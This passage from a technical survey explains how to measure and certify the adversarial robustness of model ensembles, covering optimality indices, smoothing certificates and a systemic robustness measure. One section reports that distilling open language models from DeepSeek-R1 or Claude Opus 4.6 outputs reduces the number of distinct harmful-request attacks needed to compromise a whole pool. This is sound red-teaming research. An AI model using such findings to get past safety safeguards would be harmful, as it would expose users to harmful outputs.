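The index makes attacks look similar when one image needs a much larger perturbation than the rest. If both attacks needed a perturbation of 10 for a fifth image, ε₀ would rise to 10 and both would score 99%, even though their results on the first four images were unchanged. A one-point difference between attacks can therefore be more important than it looks.

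Scionis and colleagues used the index to build their own ensembles of attacks. They started with no attacks and repeatedly gave more computation to whichever attack improved the average index most per query, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model. They chose the combinations using 17 models, then tested them on the other 13 with 1,000 images per model. The table compares their largest ensembles, which use up to 12,000 queries per image, with AutoAttack. (The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes.)

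| Norm | At least as good as AutoAttack over the whole curve | At least as good at AutoAttack's standard size | Average accuracy at that size, relative to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 models | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L-infinity | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, so the new ensembles are clearly better than AutoAttack for L2 and slightly worse for L-infinity at the standard perturbation size. The largest L2 difference was on an ImageNet model, which had 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new attacks.

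The comparison over whole curves favours the new ensembles in two ways. The frontier comes from the same pool of attacks as the ensembles, and AutoAttack is not in that pool. AutoAttack also produces only one point per run, so the researchers ran it at ten perturbation sizes and joined the points with straight lines. Where the true curve lies below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. The new ensembles also used more computation than AutoAttack, which needed between 372 and 7,006 queries per image for L2. But their smallest L2 version, with 4,000 queries, was at least as good as AutoAttack on all 13 models at the standard perturbation size.

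All the attacks in the pool rely on gradients and full access to the model. Scionis and colleagues warn that these attacks do not give accurate results for defences that hide or distort gradients. Tests of an ensemble should therefore also include attacks suited to its combining rule, such as the search on plain averages that worked against CrossMax.

### Ranking defences by the whole curve

To compare defences, Scionis and colleagues construct a hypothetical best model by taking, for each image, the largest minimal distance measured on any of the models. The resulting curve is the defence frontier. A model's Defense Optimality Index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under this frontier.

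Suppose fooling model X takes a perturbation of 0.5 on each of two images, while fooling Y takes 0.1 on one and 1.1 on the other. The frontier distances are the larger value for each image, 0.5 and 1.1, which average 0.8. X scores 0.5/0.8, or 63%, and Y scores 0.6/0.8, or 75%. But if perturbations are limited to 0.3, X is right on both images and Y on only one.

Every model's area is divided by the same number, so the index ranks models by their average minimal distance. It removes the need to choose a perturbation size, but it gives an extra 0.1 of distance the same weight whether the perturbation is invisible or obvious. Of the two CIFAR-10 models whose curves cross, the one that trails by 12 points at the standard limit scores slightly higher on the index, at 60.4% compared with 59.5%. A new defence can lower every other model's score by raising the frontier, but it cannot change their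 order.

The index needs a separate calculation for each norm. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first for L-infinity, with 87.7%, came 16th of 20 for L2, with 54.2%. Reporting results only for the norm used to train a defence will usually make the defence look more robust than it is.

Scionis and colleagues also suggest saving computation by rejecting a new model early if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000. More queries can only lower the new model's curve further, so it would also rank lower under the full test. This does not prove that the new model is less robust, because a stronger attack might lower the established model's curve by more.

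### Lower bounds for an ensemble

The simplest way to prove a lower bound on the minimal perturbation uses each member's Lipschitz constant, here the most that its margin can change per unit of distance. Suppose all members classify an input correctly, with margins mᵢ and Lipschitz constants Lᵢ. A perturbation of length ‖r‖ lowers member i's margin by at most Lᵢ‖r‖. If the ensemble averages raw scores, its answer therefore cannot change while

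‖r‖ < Σ mᵢ / Σ Lᵢ

The two models used earlier to illustrate averaging have margins of 1 and 2, and both constants are 1, so the safe radius is 1.5. The true distance is about 1.68. The safe radius is smaller because it is calculated for the worst case, in which both gradients point the same way, while the gradients of these models have an alignment of 0.6.

The proof depends on the combining rule. A majority vote among three binary classifiers fails only if at least two of them err, so it is safe against any perturbation smaller than the second-smallest individual distance. The table applies these bounds to the earlier example of three models with margins of 1, 1.2 and 2.

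| Goal | Proven safe radius | True distance |
|---|---|---|
| Any one model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Majority vote | 1.20 | 1.56 |
| Average raw score | 1.40 | 1.74 |
| All three models | 2.00 | 2.00 |

For neural networks, the gap is usually much larger because their Lipschitz constants are hard to calculate exactly. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid upper bound, but it is often too high to be useful.

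*Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) tightens the bound by combining linear bounds on the members' margins before measuring the length of the result, so parts that point in different directions can cancel out. In the two-model example, the average direction has length 0.89, and dividing the average margin of 1.5 by this length gives the true distance of 1.68. The method also optimizes the weights, because plain averaging over a few models may not produce enough cancellation. In this example, the best choice is the second model alone, whose boundary is 2.00 away.

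*Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020) compares robustness proofs for three combining rules. Under the unanimity rule, the ensemble rejects any input on which its members disagree. An attacker must therefore make every member return the same wrong class, so the ensemble is safe if at least one member is provably robust. Under the majority rule, the ensemble is safe if more than half the members are provably robust individually, but this check was almost useless for large ensembles. An averaging ensemble is one larger network, so existing verification programs can handle it directly.

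A proof that an ensemble's average score is robust also rules out an attack that makes every member choose the same wrong class. If every member scored that class above the correct one, the average would too.

Jonas and Evans trained MNIST networks to resist different kinds of error, such as attacks on even digits or on odd digits. They could certify 72.7% of test images for a single network trained to resist every kind, 78.1% for an average of two specialised networks and 85.6% for an average of ten. When the ensemble could reject images, its error rate on unaltered images fell almost to zero, but it rejected 9.7% of them. The unanimity certificate does not count a rejection as a successful attack, but if a car must react to a road sign, an attacker might be satisfied with making its classifier refuse to answer.

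*Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) proposes the Gradient Diversity Rating, which takes less computation but assumes that every member is approximately linear. This assumption can fail, as in the earlier example where members had perpendicular gradients but still shared an error. The rating may help to compare training runs, but it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on robustness.

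### Certificates from random noise

Exact verification is too slow for large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids it by changing the classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most frequent class. If a noisy copy receives this class with probability at least p, where p is above one half, no L2 perturbation shorter than

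σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With a flat boundary at distance R, noise keeps the input on the correct side with probability Φ(R/σ), and this turns out to be the worst case for any given p.

With σ = 0.25, a probability p of 90% guarantees a radius of 0.32, and 99% guarantees 0.58. The tester has to estimate p from samples, which limits the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same class, the tester can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.99993, which guarantees a radius of 0.95. Larger radii need more noise, which lowers accuracy on clean images.

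Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, worked out what an ensemble needs for a large certified radius. Let mⱼ be the amount by which member j's score for the correct class exceeds its score for a particular wrong class, and let gⱼ be the gradient of this difference. A weighted average with weights wⱼ is safe from that wrong class within radius r if

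‖Σ wⱼ gⱼ‖ ≤ (Σ wⱼ mⱼ)/r − βr Σ wⱼ

where β limits how quickly the gradient of any score can change. If the inequality fails even with a plus sign in place of the minus, the ensemble is definitely not safe at that radius.

For the two-model example with equal weights, the combined gradient has length 1.79 and the margins add up to 3. If β is zero, both conditions give a radius of 1.68. If β is 0.1, the guaranteed radius falls to 1.44, and the true distance could be as large as 2.24. Diverse gradients make the ensemble more robust because gradients in different directions have a shorter sum. Large margins also help, but a large β can cancel both advantages.

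Ordinary networks have a very large β. Averaging a network's probabilities over Gaussian noise limits β to 2/σ², but estimating the gradients in the formula then takes a lot of computation. Yang and colleagues therefore use the formula to guide training and certify the result by randomised smoothing. They combine the members' outputs for each noisy copy, then count how often the ensemble gives each answer.

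On CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 1.5, 21.9% of images could be certified for one network and 24.2% for a plain average of three. Plain averaging therefore adds very little, even with three times the computation. Training that rewarded diverse gradients and large margins raised the share to 30.3%. At a radius of 2.0, the share with this training was 20.3%, compared with 16.0% for the best earlier method. These are large radii, since good searches fooled undefended CIFAR-10 networks with perturbations of about 0.1.

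In *CEAR*, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) combine five networks trained with different amounts of noise. Each network learns from another network's probabilities instead of from class labels. Their main version gives more weight to members with higher certified accuracy. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that they could certify with σ = 1. SWEEN is an earlier smoothed ensemble.

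| L2 radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 42 | 23 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| SWEEN | 43 | 26 | 16 | 9 | 4 |
| CEAR, weighted | 47 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 8 |

With less noise (σ = 0.25), a different version did best at a radius of 0.5. Its members were all trained with the same amount of noise, and it combined their probabilities with a geometric median, which limits the influence of extreme members. It certified 51% of images, compared with 46% for SWEEN and 37% for a single network.

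CEAR improves on both of its baselines, but its certified accuracy of 15% at radius 1.5 is about half the 30.3% that Yang and colleagues reported, and below the 21.9% they reported for a single network. Differences in training probably explain much of this gap. The results also contain at least one error. On TinyImageNet, the single network's certified accuracy rises from 7% at radius 0.4 to 9% at radius 0.5, which is impossible because every image certified at 0.5 is also certified at 0.4.

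CEAR also adds noise during use to hide gradients from attackers. Sadig and colleagues report that an attack changing pixel values by up to 0.03 succeeded on 46% of CIFAR-10 images against the weighted version and on 96.6% against one network. But they attacked the single network directly, while they attacked the ensembles one member at a time and measured success across the members. A joint attack would probably do much better. The certificates don't have this problem because they don't depend on whether an attacker can follow the gradients.

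### How many inputs it takes to fool a pool of models

Certificates and robustness curves treat an ensemble as one system. When companies run separate models, it also matters how many different attacks it would take to make most of the models fail. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. For a given image and limit on perturbation size, the method searches for the fewest distinct perturbed inputs that together fool a chosen share of a pool of models. Dividing this number by the number of models gives the pool's Systemic Adversarial Robustness.

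Suppose a pool contains models A to E, and only three perturbations within the limit fool any of them.

| Input | Models fooled |
|---|---|
| P | A, B, C |
| Q | B, C, D |
| R | D, E |

P alone fools 60% of the pool, so the measure is 1/5, or 0.2, at any coverage up to 60%. Fooling four or all five models takes two inputs, P and R, so the measure rises to 0.4. It would be 1 at full coverage if each model needed its own input. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also set the measure to 1 if no set of inputs can reach the chosen coverage. A value of 1 can therefore describe a pool whose models are easy to fool one at a time or a pool that can't be fooled at that coverage.

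Finding the smallest set is the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard. The researchers estimate it with a greedy procedure:

1. Run a joint attack on all the models that no input has fooled yet.
2. Keep the input if it fools at least one of them, and remove those models from the list.
3. If it fools none, attack a single model instead, and drop that model if this fails too.
4. Repeat until the chosen share of the pool is fooled or no models remain.

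In the example, P and Q each fool three models, so the procedure could start with either. If it starts with Q, it still needs P to fool A and R to fool E, and it returns 0.6 instead of 0.4. The estimate is therefore an upper bound, and the pool may be easier to fool than the estimate implies.

There is a limit to how far off the greedy procedure can be. Let k be the smallest possible number of inputs and τ the number of models to fool. If the joint attack always fools at least a fraction α of the models that the best possible input would fool, the procedure needs at most

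(1 + (ln τ)/α) k

inputs. For 17 models, it needs at most 3.8 times the minimum with a perfect joint attack and 6.7 times with α = 0.5. But nobody can guarantee a value of α for neural networks in general, since that would solve another NP-hard problem. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore treat the formula as a guide and not as a certificate.

The first test of the measure used three pools of 20 MNIST classifiers. The networks in the least diverse pool differed only in their random starting weights. Those in the second pool also differed in training data and regularisation, and those in the most diverse pool differed in architecture as well. When pixels could change by up to 0.05, the most diverse pool needed substantially more distinct inputs than the others, and it kept an advantage at larger limits.

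Diversity may not be the only reason. The most diverse pool was also the most accurate, at 99.2% compared with 98.0% for the least diverse, and each of its convolutional networks may have been harder to fool. The joint attack may also contribute, because it maximises the average loss over the remaining models, an approach that performed badly against diverse random ensembles. A weak joint attack overestimates the number of inputs needed, most of all for diverse pools.

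In a second experiment, the 20 diverse classifiers were trained further on 240,000 digit images labelled by one teacher network, a process called distillation. The number of inputs needed to fool 85% of the pool fell substantially, but the success rate of attacks on individual models barely changed, so testing models one at a time would have missed the effect. The classifiers also shared the same new images, so a control group trained on those images with their original labels would help show how much of the effect came from the teacher.

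The researchers found a similar pattern in language models, where an attack is an altered request that makes a model give a harmful answer. They fine-tuned pools of six and eight open models on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and then on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the average number of distinct attacks needed to compromise every model.

| Pool | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 |
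|---|---|---|---|
| 6 models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| 8 models | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

Part of this fall may come from individual models becoming weaker. In a pool of ten smaller models, individual robustness fell by 5.3% after distillation from DeepSeek-R1, while systemic robustness at 85% coverage fell by 15.0%.

The paper refers to both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 because it contains two experiments. The main one, shown in the table, used outputs from version 4.6. A smaller test in the appendix used eight models that other developers had already fine-tuned on outputs attributed to version 4.5. The appendix test is less reliable, partly because it used 25 harmful requests for the original models and 22 for the fine-tuned ones.

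A seller could apply the measure to the copies it distributes. If there are forty copies and a single input makes them all err, the score is 1/40, or 0.025, at full coverage. But the calculation assumes the attacker can search every copy, so a high score does not show how well an input found on a few copies would work on the rest. Measuring that requires testing the input on copies that were not used in the search.

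### A reporting checklist

The following example shows what a complete report might contain. It describes an invented test of a seller's twenty copies.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make one unseen copy return any wrong class |
| Combining rule | None, because each copy answers alone |
| Copies held | 1, 2, 3 and 8, with full access; one attempt on the victim's copy |
| Norm | L2, with pixels from 0 to 1 and clipping to this range |
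| Full curve | Accuracy of the victim's copy at every size from 0 to 2 |
| Attacks tried | ALMA, FMN and SuperDeepFool on averaged scores, plus an adaptive attack; 1,000 gradients each |
| Sample size | 1,000 images and 20 random choices of pool and victim |
| Replication rate on unseen copies | 12% at an L2 limit of 1.0 with three copies held (113 of the 940 images that fooled all three) |
| Type of bound | Upper bound on accuracy, lower bound on the attacker's success |

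For an ensemble that picks members at random, the curve should show expected accuracy, and the report should state how many times the attacker can submit the same input.

The sample size determines which differences are worth discussing. At an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 images and about 3 with 1,000. Repeating the test with different copies matters as much as adding images, because some pairs of copies share far more errors than others.

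A replication rate should always be reported with the success rate on the attacker's copies. For HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10, for example, the replication rate was the same with fixed and adaptive attractors, but 2.4% of all images fooled both the attacker's copy and the victim's with fixed attractors, compared with 1.1% with adaptive ones.

Finally, the report should say in which direction each figure could be wrong, apart from sampling error.

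| Figure | Type of bound |
|---|---|
| Distance found by a search | Upper bound on the minimal perturbation |
| Average-perturbation score or area under the curve | Upper bound on the true value |
| Accuracy under attack | Upper bound on accuracy under the best attack |
| Certified radius or certified accuracy | Lower bound on the true value |
| Replication rate of one attack | Lower bound on the highest rate any attack could reach |
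| Greedy estimate of Systemic Adversarial Robustness | Upper bound on the true value |
| Attack or Defense Optimality Index | Neither, because it depends on the pool |

Upper and lower bounds are most useful together. If a tester certifies 30% of images at some radius and the best attack leaves 45% correctly classified at the same radius, the true accuracy under attack is between 30% and 45%. Both figures must describe the same system, so a tester who certifies a smoothed ensemble must also attack the smoothed ensemble.
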